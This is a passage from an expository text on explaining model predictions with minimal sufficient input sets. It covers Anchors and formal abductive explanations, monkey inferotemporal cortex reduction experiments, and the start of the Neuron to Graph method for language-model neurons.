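A simpler version keeps only one candidate per round, so it can't undo a bad choice. In the "not bad" example, all five words tie at 0.5 in the first round, so the simpler version might pick "movie" and end with {movie, not, bad}. A search that keeps ten candidates would keep all five words and find {not, bad} in the second round. In a 200-word review, though, the ten candidates kept might include neither word, and any anchor built from them would contain at least one useless word.

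Steps 3 and 4 require estimates of precision, and each sample requires one run of the model. Taking the same number of samples for every candidate would waste runs on clearly poor ones. Ribeiro and colleagues treat the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate is a machine, and each sampled variation is a play that scores 1 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes.

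They use an existing algorithm, KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate's precision. If a share p of n samples kept the prediction, the interval contains every value q for which

n × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β

where β is larger when the user wants more confidence. To find the single best candidate, the algorithm takes the one with the highest average so far and, among the others, the one with the highest upper limit. It draws one more sample for each and updates their intervals. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than ε above the leader's lower limit. Most of the samples therefore go to candidates that are hard to separate. If A\* is the truly best candidate, the chosen A satisfies

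P(prec(A) ≥ prec(A\*) − ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Ribeiro and colleagues set ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.05. When the algorithm keeps ten candidates, it guarantees that the worst of them is within ε of the worst of the true top ten.

Even the best candidates may fall short of the threshold τ, so the program keeps sampling until a candidate's lower limit is above τ or its upper limit is below τ. If the prediction stays the same in every one of n samples, the lower limit is e^(−β/n). For one candidate checked once at 95% confidence, β is ln 20, or about 3, and the lower limit passes 0.95 after 59 samples. The real algorithm uses a larger β because it compares many candidates and checks them repeatedly.

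The final guarantee, P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, covers only sampling error. Up to 5% of variations may still get a different prediction, the prediction may also differ on inputs that D never produces, and the rule may contain an unnecessary condition.

Anchors can be as strange as the fragments from input reduction. A network that answers questions about photographs replied "dog" to "What animal is featured in this picture?", and the anchor was the single word "What". The network gave the same answer to "What floor is featured in this picture?" and "What toenail is paired in this flowchart?" This is better evidence than the Tesla question that input reduction shortened to "did", because these questions are of normal length and the answer still doesn't depend on most of their words.

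### Predicting a model with one rule

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. The students worked with one classifier that predicted whether a person earned over $50,000 and another that predicted whether a released prisoner would be rearrested. They first saw ten predictions without explanations and guessed the classifier's output for ten new people. They guessed again after seeing one explanation and again after seeing two. Each student saw anchors for one classifier and LIME weights for the other.

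For two photographs, the students also predicted a network's answers to 20 questions before and after seeing an explanation. In every task, they could choose "I don't know" and were told to make a prediction only when very confident. The table shows the share of their predictions that were right and, in brackets, the share of cases in which they made a prediction.

| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
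|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% (79.6%) | 68.3% (89.2%) | 100.0% (43.1%) |
| Rearrest | 83.1% (63.5%) | 98.1% (55.4%) | 97.8% (24.6%) |
| First photograph | 61.5% (39.8%) | 57.5% (71.5%) | 93.0% (31.9%) |
| Second photograph | 68.4% (30.8%) | 76.3% (54.2%) | 98.9% (27.3%) |

With an anchor, students answered less often but were nearly always right. They also took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction, compared with 9 to 29 for LIME. The advantage was less consistent after a second explanation. Students' predictions on rearrest were then 95.8% correct with anchors and 72.9% with LIME, but on income they were 87.4% correct with anchors and 89.9% with LIME.

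In a larger simulation on tabular data, Ribeiro and colleagues applied each anchor to every new row that met its conditions. The anchor's prediction matched the model's on 93% to 99.7% of these rows, depending on the dataset and model, but the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of rows. The new rows came from the same datasets as the old ones, so neither test shows how the models treat unusual combinations of values.

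### From almost always to always

A stricter standard requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible completion. Let the input have feature values v₁, …, vₘ and prediction c. A set X of features meets the standard if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = c

Researchers call X an abductive explanation if it meets this standard and no proper subset of it does. For inputs with a fixed number of features, such an explanation is a subset-minimal set that is sufficient in any context.

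The test is monotone because fixing another feature only narrows the set of completions, and a statement true of all the completions is also true of any subset of them. Removing features one at a time therefore ends in a subset-minimal set, as shown at the start for any monotone test.

Sampling can't establish that a prediction never changes, but for some models a proof can. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, checked anchors this way for boosted trees. A boosted-tree model consists of many small decision trees. Each tree adds a number to the score of one class, and the model predicts the class with the highest total. Ignatiev and colleagues translated the trees into logical formulas. A solver then either found an input that met the anchor's conditions but got a different prediction, or proved that none existed.

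Their smallest example classifies animals with seven trees, one per class, and each tree checks one feature. The reptile score is 0.0290 for a venomous animal and −0.0445 for any other. The amphibian score is 0.0079 for an animal without a tail and −0.0547 for one with a tail. The other five classes each depend on a different feature: having feathers, having six legs, having fins, giving milk or lacking a backbone. Each class scores above 0.1 if the animal has its feature and below −0.05 otherwise.

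The model correctly classifies a pitviper as a reptile. The Anchors program returned four conditions for this prediction: no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. None of the model's seven trees checks hair or teeth, so two of the conditions concern features that can't affect the prediction. The anchor also omits several features that can affect it. The two irrelevant conditions may have been included by chance, since the search treats candidates with similar precision as equally good.

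Two correct sets follow from the scores, and each is an abductive explanation with six features. Both specify no feathers, no milk, no fins, a backbone and no legs, and the sixth feature is either the tail or the venom. With the shared features fixed, fixing the tail keeps the reptile score above the amphibian score even if the animal isn't venomous, and fixing the venom keeps the reptile score highest even without a tail.

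For the main experiment, Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets about people and loans, with 50 trees per class and up to three questions per tree. They checked an anchor for every distinct row. The table also gives the average number of features in the anchors and in the subset-minimal sets that the solver proved sufficient.

| Dataset and prediction | Anchors proved insufficient | Features in anchor | Features in proven set | Features in data |
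|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 | 12 |
| Lending (bad loans) | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 9 |
| Recidivism (rearrest) | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 | 15 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 11 |
| German (credit risk) | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 | 21 |

Lending is probably the exception because the prediction depends mostly on one feature, the credit score. Ribeiro and colleagues found that a very high or very low score determined the prediction by itself.

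These results are compatible with the simulation, where anchors for boosted trees were right on 96.2% of the new rows they covered for income and 94.8% for rearrest. The models weren't identical, but both findings can be true of the same anchor, because a rule that fails for one row in 20 meets the 95% standard and still has counterexamples. Under the proof, a rule that fails for one combination in a million is also insufficient, just like a rule that fails half the time.

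*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) defends the strict check by quoting Ribeiro and colleagues' description of an anchor as a rule under which changes to the other features "do not matter". Taken literally, this means that the anchor is sufficient for every completion. But Ribeiro and colleagues' formal definition requires only that the prediction hold with high probability, so the proofs refute their informal description but not the formal guarantee.

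### Proofs for neural networks and for weighted sums

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on three image networks. For 100 images per network, they examined anchors and sufficient input subsets found with Carter and colleagues' backward selection. The table shows the share that were truly sufficient.

| Images | Anchors | Sufficient input subsets |
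|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 25% | 22% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 17% | 6% |

The check tested a much weaker property than sufficiency for every completion. It allowed each pixel outside the set to change by at most 0.01, or 0.001 for CIFAR-10, on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1. Any set that failed would also fail if those pixels could take any value, but a set that passed might fail under larger changes.

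The low figures may partly reflect how fragile the networks are. A solver searches for the worst combination of tiny changes, and image networks' predictions often change under tiny changes chosen on purpose. Bassan and colleagues used the smaller limit for CIFAR-10 because that network was not very robust. A set of pixels could preserve the prediction through thousands of random replacements and still fail the solver's check.

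The sets that resist such changes are also large. With a time limit on the search, Bassan and colleagues' proven sets averaged 204 of 784 pixels for digits and 308 of 1,024 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 sets had more than ten times as many pixels as Carter and colleagues' subsets for other CIFAR-10 networks.

Deciding whether a counterexample exists for a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Bassan and colleagues save time by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network gives a range for each class score, wide enough to contain the original network's score. If the range for the predicted class is above all the others, the kept pixels are sufficient for the original network too. If the ranges overlap, the program tests the suspected counterexample on the original network. If the prediction doesn't change, the program splits some merged neurons and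 checks again. Merging cut the average time for a digit from 208 seconds to 122, but a traffic sign still took almost three hours.

Smallest sufficient sets are far easier to find for classifiers based on weighted sums. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (Fernandes and Rocha, 2026) studies classifiers that multiply each feature by a weight, add the results and compare the total with a threshold. Suppose three features range from 0 to 1 and have weights 5, 3 and 1, all three equal 1, and the total must be at least 6. With nothing fixed, the total could be as low as 0. Fixing the first feature guarantees at least 5, and fixing the second as well guarantees at least 8, so these two are enough. Fixing features in order of how much each raises the guaranteed total, until it reaches the threshold, always gives a smallest sufficient set. The time needed grows only slightly faster than the number of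 features.

Their classifiers can also decline to answer when the total falls between two thresholds. Explaining such a case means finding a set of inputs that keeps the total between those thresholds, and their formulation of that problem is NP-hard. In practice, solving it took 0.17 seconds per digit image. For digits that the classifier did label, finding a set took 0.02 seconds, while the Anchors program took more than four minutes. Fernandes and Rocha call the anchors shorter but unfaithful, though their experiments measured only time and size.

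A neuron also takes a weighted sum before applying its fixed function. If the incoming numbers have known limits, the same sorting finds the smallest set of them that is enough to keep the sum above a threshold. This set consists of the neuron's immediate inputs, not the words of the text.

### Counterexamples that cannot occur

A solver that considers every combination of values includes impossible ones, such as a husband who isn't married. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) argue that such cases make correct explanations look wrong and proven ones longer than necessary.

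One of their examples is a short list of rules that predicts a high income for anyone married, a low income for any other man who isn't listed as a husband, and a high income for everyone else. A separated man whose relationship is "not in family" gets a low prediction. The abductive explanation needs his marital status, relationship and sex. If his marital status weren't fixed, it could change to married while his relationship stayed "not in family", which would change the prediction to high. But in the small table behind this example, every man listed as "not in family" is separated. If this is given to the solver as a constraint, relationship and sex are enough.

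Yu and colleagues automatically extracted such facts in the form of if-then rules that have no exceptions in the training data. They then repeated the check on anchors for 62 versions of 24 datasets, with three kinds of model. One kind was the binarized neural network, whose weights and activations take only two values.

| Model | Correct anchors, all combinations allowed | Correct anchors, extracted rules applied |
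|---|---|---|
| Decision lists | 24.0% | 73.9% |
| Boosted trees | 13.9% | 73.0% |
| Binarized neural networks | 6.6% | 70.1% |

Most of the counterexamples to these anchors broke a pattern in the data. But the right-hand column may be too generous to the anchors. The average rule failed on about 1% of the rows Yu and colleagues held back, and a dataset had around 2,000 rules. A new row could easily break several of them, and the solver would then treat a real person as impossible. Even with the rules, more than a quarter of the anchors failed, and some counterexamples, such as the toad, clearly do occur.

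Whether to exclude impossible inputs depends on the claim. They are a distraction when the goal is to predict what a model will do with ordinary data, but testing a claim about mechanism may require them, because they can be the only inputs that separate two features that always occur together. For example, "Angeles" nearly always follows "Los", so ordinary text can hardly show whether a component responds to one word or needs both, while an unnatural phrase like "San Angeles" can.

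Yu and colleagues give an example where background knowledge produces an explanation that is nearly the reverse of the mechanism. A classifier outputs 1 if at least two of the inputs a, b and c are 1. For a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the only abductive explanation is {a, b}. But if a and b are always 1 in the data when c is 0, then c = 0 guarantees an output of 1, and {c} becomes a valid explanation. Under the classifier's rule, c = 0 counts against an output of 1, so {c} describes the computation poorly even though it reliably predicts the output.

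For this reason, sufficiency for every completion suits a claim about mechanism better in principle. But a single very unusual combination of feature values can force a feature into the set, which may explain why the credit-risk model needed nine features on average. Nobody can yet formally prove this kind of sufficiency for a large language model. A researcher studying one of its components can instead state the distribution, report the precision, and search for counterexamples, including unnatural ones. One counterexample is enough to show that a set isn't sufficient for every completion, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is.

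### Why fixing another feature can lower precision

A compromise is to compute the probability exactly but accept less than certainty. In *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations*, Izza, Huang and colleagues (2022) look for sets of features that keep the prediction in at least a share δ of all completions, counting each completion equally. Here δ is a precision threshold, like τ above, not the error probability of the bandit procedure. In their three-feature decision tree example, guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing features 1 and 3. Fixing feature 3 alone keeps the prediction in 15 of 16 completions, or 93.75%, so it is enough when δ is 0.93.

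Sufficiency is not monotonic for the shorter sets, so fixing one more feature can make a sufficient set insufficient. If the prediction stays the same for every completion, it also stays the same for those that remain after another feature is fixed. But when it only has to stay the same on average, the remaining completions may be ones where it changes more often.

One example is a classifier that Marques-Silva gives as a truth table. It has four inputs, each on or off, and it outputs 1 when the fourth is on and exactly two of the first three are on. With all four on, it outputs 0.

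| Inputs held on | Completions with output 0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| none | 13 of 16 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 2 of 2 | 1 |

Suppose the threshold is 0.8. A program that starts with all four inputs and removes one at a time can drop the fourth. It then stops at {1, 2, 3}, because removing any one of these lowers the precision to 0.75, so it never reaches the empty set, which also meets the threshold.

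An empty set that passes shows only that 0 is the usual output, and checking it first would reveal that. But removing inputs one at a time can also stop too early when the empty set fails. For example, suppose a new classifier has a fifth input and outputs "yes" exactly when that input is on and the old classifier outputs 0. With all five inputs on, it outputs "yes". The empty set now has a precision of 13/32, or 0.41, while {5} has 13/16. Removal stops at {1, 2, 3, 5} and reports four inputs, although {5} alone would pass. The Anchors search starts with the empty set and adds inputs, so it would try {5} in its first round.

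The difficulty of finding a set depends on the kind of model and on how small the set must be. If the set must guarantee the model's output, finding a subset-minimal one for boosted trees takes one solver call per feature, although each call may be slow. Finding a smallest set is harder, probably even for a program that could solve any NP problem instantly.

Finding a smallest set that meets a probability threshold is NP^PP-hard when the model can be any logical circuit. A program has to search through exponentially many sets and count over exponentially many inputs to test each one. Decision trees are easier because a program can count completions branch by branch. Izza and colleagues find a 1-minimal set for a decision tree in polynomial time. Finding a subset-minimal or smallest set for a tree is in NP. For naive Bayes classifiers, which combine separate evidence from each feature, the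 time needed to find a 1-minimal set also depends on the size of the numbers involved.

In the experiments, the 1-minimal sets were usually subset-minimal as well. The failure in the five-input example may therefore be uncommon for these simple models, but this is weak evidence that it is uncommon for neurons in a language model.

### Sufficient sets and minimal changes

The counterpart of a sufficient set is a set of features that can flip the prediction. A set Y can do this if changing only features in Y can change the prediction. If no proper subset of Y can also flip it, researchers call Y a contrastive explanation.

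Changing any one of five features is enough to change the pitviper's class. Adding feathers makes it a bird, adding milk makes it a mammal, adding fins makes it a fish, giving it six legs makes it an insect, and removing its backbone makes it an invertebrate. Removing only the tail or only the venom doesn't change the class, but removing both makes it an amphibian. The minimal flipping sets are therefore the five single features and the pair {tail, venom}.

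An abductive explanation contains at least one feature from every contrastive explanation, meaning every minimal set of features that can be changed to flip the prediction. Otherwise, someone could flip the prediction without changing any of the features the abductive explanation fixes. Conversely, if a set of features overlaps every contrastive explanation, then fixing that set guarantees the prediction, because the remaining features contain no set that can flip it. The abductive explanations are therefore exactly the subset-minimal sets that overlap every contrastive explanation, and the same is true with the two kinds exchanged.

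For the pitviper, any sufficient set must include the five single features and either the tail or the venom, which gives the same two explanations as before. They share five features, so Carter and colleagues' method would find only one of them. A researcher who has every minimal flipping set can work out all the minimal sufficient sets, though there may be exponentially many of either.

The relation also explains why Wang, Wang and Wang's combined requirement selects the mixed pairs {Manhattan, New} and {Manhattan, York} for the invented component. Switching the component off requires breaking both triggers, so these pairs are its minimal flipping sets.

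Yu and colleagues proved that the relation still holds when background knowledge excludes some inputs. Excluding inputs leaves fewer ways to change the prediction, so sufficient sets tend to shrink and flipping sets to grow. For boosted trees on the income data, the average size of the smallest sufficient sets fell from 5.0 features to 2.8, and that of the smallest flipping sets rose from 1.1 to 2.1.

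The relation no longer holds with a probability threshold. In the four-input classifier, switching off any one of the first three inputs changes the output, so {1}, {2} and {3} are all flipping sets. But the empty set, which overlaps none of them, passes at a threshold of 0.8.

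## Visual cortex cells and the simplified image

Anchors, proofs and the earlier reductions explain the output of an entire program or network. Neuroscientists were reducing inputs to study single components before delta debugging existed. The components were cells in a monkey's brain, the inputs were pictures, and a cell's activation was its firing rate.

The cells are in the front part of the inferotemporal cortex, the last purely visual stage of the brain's pathway for recognizing objects. Researchers can't show a cell every possible picture while recording from it with an electrode, so they need a way to narrow the search. Tanaka (1996), in *Inferotemporal Cortex and Object Vision*, describes two methods that Charles Gross's group tried. In the first, they built outlines by adding simple waves around a circle. This was unpromising because a cell's response to a combined outline was far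 from the sum of its responses to the separate waves. In the second, they started with an object that made the cell fire and imitated it with paper cutouts to find out which features mattered.

### Tanaka's reduction method

Tanaka and his colleagues developed the second approach into a systematic procedure.

1. Find a cell and show the anesthetized monkey many three-dimensional models of animals and plants, from different angles.
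2. Film the most effective models, show the pictures on a monitor, and choose the one that produces the strongest response.
3. Simplify that picture step by step while recording from the cell, for example by removing color or texture, or by replacing a complicated outline with a plain shape.
4. Stop when the picture can't get any simpler without weakening the response.

The feature left after simplification is the cell's critical feature, which *Functional architecture in monkey inferotemporal cortex revealed by in vivo optical imaging* (Wang, Tanifuji and Tanaka, 1998) defines as the simplest feature sufficient for maximal activation. For one cell Tanaka studied, a picture of a water bottle was reduced to an upright ellipse with a projection pointing down.

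Another cell responded most strongly to a model of a pear. The cell's critical feature was a rounded head sticking out to the upper left of a rounded body, with a smooth, concave neck between them. Tanaka then varied this shape.

| Change to the shape | Effect on the response |
|---|---|
| Head alone, or body alone | No response |
| Square head | No response |
| Body cut in half | Falls by 51% |
| Neck with sharp corners | Falls by 78% |
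| Straight neck | Falls by 85% |
| Wider or longer head | Little effect |

These extra tests are more informative than the reduction because they show which similar images fail to activate the cell. They suggest an interaction, since neither the head nor the body has any effect alone.

The threshold in Tanaka's method is much stricter than the half-maximum that Foote and colleagues used for language-model neurons, but the search is less systematic than ddmin's. The experimenter has to think of each simplification, so the result is minimal only among the versions there was time to try. It also isn't a subset of the original, because the experimenter can replace a photograph of a bottle with an ellipse.

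The result also depends on which objects the experimenter shows first. Tanaka's group trained two monkeys for a year to tell 28 shapes apart. About 25% of the cells they then tested responded more strongly to one of those shapes than to any of the usual animal and plant models. In untrained monkeys, 5% did. For all of these cells, a reduction that began with the best animal or plant would not have started from the object that drew the strongest response.

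### From cells to columns

After finding critical features for hundreds of cells, Tanaka concluded that most cells in this area need features more complex than the edges and colors that activate cells at the first stage of the visual cortex, but less complex than whole objects. Some cells that responded to faces were an exception. Tanaka's group recorded five face cells with one electrode. One still responded when they reduced the face to eyes and a nose, but they found nothing simpler than a face for the other four.

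They also found that neighboring cells respond to similar features. When they pushed an electrode straight down into the cortex, cells through nearly its whole depth responded to the first cell's critical feature or a variant of it. When they pushed it in at a slant, cells did so only over about 0.4 mm. Tanaka inferred that the area consists of columns, each containing cells with similar critical features. Dividing the area's surface into 0.5 mm squares gives about 1,300 squares.

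Optical imaging supports this. Active brain tissue takes oxygen from the blood, so the tissue looks darker under red light. Wang, Tanifuji and Tanaka showed monkeys the critical features they had found with electrodes, and saw dark patches about 0.5 mm across. One patch covered the electrode's earlier position.

The columns are good evidence that critical features are not accidents of single recordings, because a feature found by simplifying pictures based on only one cell's responses also activated neighboring cells. But this doesn't show that the feature is the best stimulus for any of these cells. If neighboring cells have similar functions, a picture that activates one for an incidental reason will probably activate the others for the same reason.

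### Patches that appear when a picture gets simpler

The cells' responses often grew as the picture got simpler. This is unexpected if each column simply signals that its feature is present, because removing features should then only switch columns off. The experimenter may have improved the size or angle of the critical feature while simplifying the picture, or the removed parts may have been suppressing the cell.

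In *Complex Objects Are Represented in Macaque Inferotemporal Cortex by the Combination of Feature Columns*, Tsunoda, Yamane and colleagues (2001) used optical imaging to compare the patches of cortex activated by pictures of objects with those activated by simplified versions. In five of 12 pairs, the simplified picture activated only some of the patches that the original did, as expected. In the other seven, it activated new patches, and in five of those it also lost some of the original ones.

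One of the objects was a fire extinguisher, which activated three patches. The body of the extinguisher alone activated two of those and a new one. Tsunoda and colleagues then recorded from single cells in the patches. Cells in the new patch responded to a rectangular shape, but a curved line inhibited them. The hose in the full picture was presumably such a line.

Cells in one of the original patches also responded to a rectangular shape, but the curved line didn't inhibit them. The two groups therefore had the same critical feature but responded differently to the fire extinguisher. Anyone who knew only their critical features would have thought they did the same thing, which is another example of the problem of nonmonotonic dependence.

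Tsunoda and colleagues concluded that the brain represents an object by a combination of active and inactive columns. On this view, an inactive column is also informative, because something in the picture may be suppressing it. In their account, the simplified pictures are still a guide to what each column detects, but other features turn the column off.

### A face unit that looks like a detector of sharp protrusions

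In *Stimulus Simplification and Object Representation*, Knoblich and Riesenhuber (2002) tested whether cells tuned to whole objects could produce the same data. They ran the pictures from Tsunoda's group through a computer model of the visual cortex in which they had set every unit's function themselves.

The model alternates between two kinds of layer. In one, units compare part of the image with a template. In the other, each unit takes the largest of its inputs, so it responds to a pattern wherever it appears within some range. Near the top, 256 units respond to fairly complex features. Knoblich and Riesenhuber connected these to 200 face units and set the connections so that each face unit responded most strongly to a different face.

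They used four original pictures and 12 simplified ones, which made 12 pairs. A unit counted as active if its response, between 0 and 1, exceeded a threshold. They repeated the comparison with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

At thresholds of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the face units gave the same counts as the monkeys: five pairs in which units only became inactive, two in which they only became active, and five with both. The counts were similar at all thresholds from 0.1 to 0.7. The 256 feature units matched less well. Too many of them became active when the picture was simplified, mainly because the simplified fire extinguishers had higher contrast.

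This exact match is less impressive than it sounds, because it concerns three totals that add up to 12. If two agree, the third must too, and the totals can match even if individual pairs behave differently in the model and the monkey. Knoblich and Riesenhuber also compared individual model units with patches that each contain many cells. The match does show that new activity after a simplification isn't evidence for columns that detect simple features, because units tuned to whole faces produce it too.

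Their second result bears more directly on the reduction method. Tsunoda and colleagues had recorded from a cell whose responses to the fire extinguisher and its simplified versions suggested that it needed sharp protrusions. Knoblich and Riesenhuber found a face unit with a similar pattern. It responded weakly to the whole fire extinguisher, more strongly as the picture got simpler, and most strongly to the handle. An experimenter following the procedure would have concluded that the unit detected sharp protrusions. But its response to the face it was tuned to was 1.0, about twice its response to the handle, and that face had no obvious sharp protrusions.

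This can happen in a hypothetical unit that takes three measurements of an image, adds up how far they are from the same measurements of a particular face, and responds with 1 minus a tenth of the total.

| Image | Measurements | Total difference | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The face | 6, 2, 5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Fire extinguisher | 8, 5, 1 | 9 | 0.1 |
| Extinguisher without hose | 7, 4, 1 | 7 | 0.3 |
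| Handle alone | 6, 3, 1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Handle as a plain bar | 4, 2, 0 | 7 | 0.3 |

The first two simplifications bring the first two measurements closer to those of the face, so the response rises. The third measurement is too low from the start, and removing things from the picture doesn't raise it. The last simplification makes the match worse, so the search stops at the handle. The unit only measures resemblance to a face and has no rule about hoses or protrusions, even though the hose seems to suppress it.

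Knoblich and Riesenhuber describe simplification as following one path through an infinite-dimensional space of shapes. The path starts at the picture the experimenter chose, and the available simplifications limit each step. Even if the response rises at every step, the path may not be heading toward the best stimulus. Truncating text for language-model neurons also follows a single path.

What the experimenter considers simpler may not be simpler for the system either. Knoblich and Riesenhuber point out that a pattern that looks simple to a person may activate more of a visual system's filters than one that looks complicated. A minimal recognizable image likewise depends on whether a person or a network is viewing it.

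### What this means for real cells

The simulation proves that the procedure can fail badly without any sign of failure. It doesn't prove that the cell Tsunoda and colleagues recorded was a face cell, or that Tanaka's critical features are generally wrong. Knoblich and Riesenhuber knew what their simulated unit computed because they had built it, but nobody has that knowledge of the real cell.

The test also put the procedure at a disadvantage compared with Tanaka's normal practice. He began with the most effective of many objects, whereas the fire extinguisher barely activated the face unit. If the first set of objects had included a suitable face, the reduction would have started there. Tanaka's reductions for face cells ended with faces, or in one case with eyes and a nose. In another simulation, described in *A convolutional neural network model of the neural responses of inferotemporal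 cortex*, Rohit and Chakravarthy (2011) trained a small network on 12 images from the monkey research and picked out neurons that responded distinctly to one image. When they showed a reduced version of that image, the response of its neurons dropped sharply. So a reduction that starts from the right image may stop early instead of ending at something irrelevant.

But starting from the best image in a set helps only if that set contains something close to what the cell responds to most. Researchers can probably arrange this more easily for faces, which they already suspect matter to monkeys, than for a feature nobody has thought of.

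Knoblich and Riesenhuber also doubt that "feature detector" and "object detector" are different categories. They could have connected a face unit to only the few feature units that its face activates most. The unit would still respond maximally to that face, but as the number of connections fell, more and more other objects would also activate it strongly. With one connection left, it would detect a single feature. Tanaka (2017), in *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex*, still holds that moderately complex features determine what single cells respond to. He looks for object categories in the joint activity of many cells. In recordings from 674 cells, objects from the same category tended to produce similar patterns of activity.

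### Parts alone and parts in place

Some later experiments test whether a cell responds to a part both on its own and inside the whole, without asking which stimulus is best. *Recognition of Objects and Their Component Parts* (Wachsmuth, Oram and Perrett, 1994) reports 53 cells that responded to the sight of a whole human body. Of these, 17 also responded to the head but not to the rest of the body, and five responded to the rest of the body but not to the head. For these 22 cells, one region of the picture was sufficient to produce a response.

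The reverse can also happen. Zafirova and Vogels (2025), in *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, showed monkeys pictures of a computer-generated monkey, and of its head and its headless body alone, each in the same position as in the full picture. Some cells responded to the head or the body alone but not to the complete monkey. About half of the most extreme cases involved a normal posture, so the effect wasn't just a reaction to the strange pictures in which the monkey's head was on backwards. For such a cell, the head may be sufficient alone but not in context. A reduction that started from the complete monkey could never reveal this, because the cell doesn't respond to the complete monkey.

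Cutting out part of an image can also create new features. Sripati and Olson (2010), in *Responses to compound objects in monkey inferotemporal cortex*, question the common view that these cells need a particular combination of parts. Most of the evidence for that view came from parts that touched, and touching parts form a new shape where they meet. When they kept the parts separate, the parts' effects on a cell added up almost exactly. The effects of touching parts deviated more from a simple sum, but still only slightly.

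Tanaka's pear cell may be an example. The head and the body had no effect separately, but neither picture contained the complete neck, and changing the neck greatly reduced the response. The cell may need the head and body together, or it may need the curves where they join. But the neck can't be the whole explanation, because a square head also eliminated the response.

Pramod and Arun (2017), in *Symmetric Objects Become Special in Perception Because of Generic Computations in Neurons*, avoided isolated parts for a similar reason, which is that a part cut from an object has extra features where the cut was made. They put seven shapes in every combination on the two ends of a stem, which gave 49 objects. They estimated what each shape contributed at each end by modeling the response to a whole object as the sum of its parts' contributions. Across 180 cells, the correlation between the fitted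 and actual responses averaged 0.68. The method needs no neutral replacement for missing parts because every object is complete, but the experimenter has to be able to assemble the objects from interchangeable pieces, which is harder with a photograph of an object such as a fire extinguisher.

### Testing a fragment on other objects

If someone had used the fire extinguisher's handle to predict the face unit's response to faces, it would have been easy to reject as the unit's main feature. Owaki, Vidal-Naquet and colleagues (2018) based their search on this kind of prediction in *Searching for visual features that explain response variance of face neurons*. They looked for the image fragment that best predicted responses to a large set of objects, rather than simplifying one effective picture.

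They recorded from 51 places in the inferotemporal cortex that respond strongly to faces. At each place they averaged the activity through the depth of the cortex, so their results describe columns rather than single cells. They cut 560,000 candidate fragments from 7,753 photographs that the monkeys had not seen during the recordings. They converted the fragments and the objects into maps of edges and colors, roughly as the first stage of the visual cortex does.

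A fragment's predicted response to an object depends on how closely it matches the most similar part of that object:

R = max exp(−[α d₁² + (1 − α) d₂²])

Here d₁ is the difference in edges, d₂ is the difference in colors, and α sets their relative weight. The maximum is over all positions in the object and a range of sizes. A perfect match gives 1, and a poor match gives a value near 0. Owaki and colleagues calculated R for every object and chose the fragment whose predictions correlated best with the recorded responses.

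Such a large search will find something that fits even if the data are meaningless. The search covered over 220 million candidates, counting the different settings for color and size. For one place in the cortex, the best fragment had a correlation of 0.82 across 104 pictures. When Owaki and colleagues randomly reassigned the responses to different pictures, the best fragment still reached 0.47 on average.

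They therefore showed another monkey 1,000 pictures, chose the best fragments using half of them, and tested those fragments on the other half. The average correlation was 0.59 on the first half and 0.53 on the second. The predictions generalize, but a correlation of 0.53 accounts for only about 28% of the variation in the responses.

The fragments that best predicted the cells' responses were moderately complex, like Tanaka's critical features. Simple striped patches and whole faces generally predicted the responses less well, even when Owaki and colleagues compared similar numbers of candidates. The agreement with Tanaka's results is useful because the two methods have different weaknesses, but it doesn't prove that the cells detect those particular fragments.

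The best fragment for one place in the cortex came from a photograph of a pelican by a fence. The horizontal bars of the fence matched the eyes and mouth of a monkey's face, and the bird's beak supplied one of the slanted edges. The full table of responses shows that the cells there respond much more to faces than to other objects, but someone who looked only at the fragment might have called this a fence detector. The best fragment came from a face for only three of the 35 places in the first two hemispheres.

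In 17 of those 35, fragments from different photographs predicted the responses about equally well. The method can't yet show whether the fragments share a structure that isn't obvious to the eye or the column contains cells that respond to different things.

The formula also can't represent the suppression that Tsunoda and colleagues found, because it uses only the best match in the picture. Adding a curved line elsewhere can raise the predicted response or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. To describe a cell that responds to a rectangle unless a curved line is nearby, the formula would need a second fragment with a negative effect.

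Owaki and colleagues did not show the chosen fragments to the monkeys. They say doing so would be the more conclusive test, but many different pictures produce the same map of edges and colors, so it isn't clear which picture to show. They also suggest using the method on units in artificial networks. A researcher could show such a unit many of those pictures and measure its response to each.

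## Language model neurons and the shortest context that activates them

Owaki and colleagues judged an image fragment by how well it predicted a cell's responses to other pictures. Foote and colleagues apply a similar standard to text. Their method, Neuron to Graph, shortens the texts that most strongly activate a neuron and combines them into a set of patterns. It then checks how well those patterns predict when the neuron fires in other texts.

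They used it on a small language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons, or 18,432 in total. The model's activation function, SoLU, makes it less likely that many neurons in a layer fire at once. This tends to make each neuron easier to interpret, so the results are probably better than they would be for an ordinary model of the same size.

### From 20 texts to a graph

The program does the following for each neuron.

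1. Take the 20 texts in the training data that produce the neuron's highest activations, and set ten of them aside for testing.
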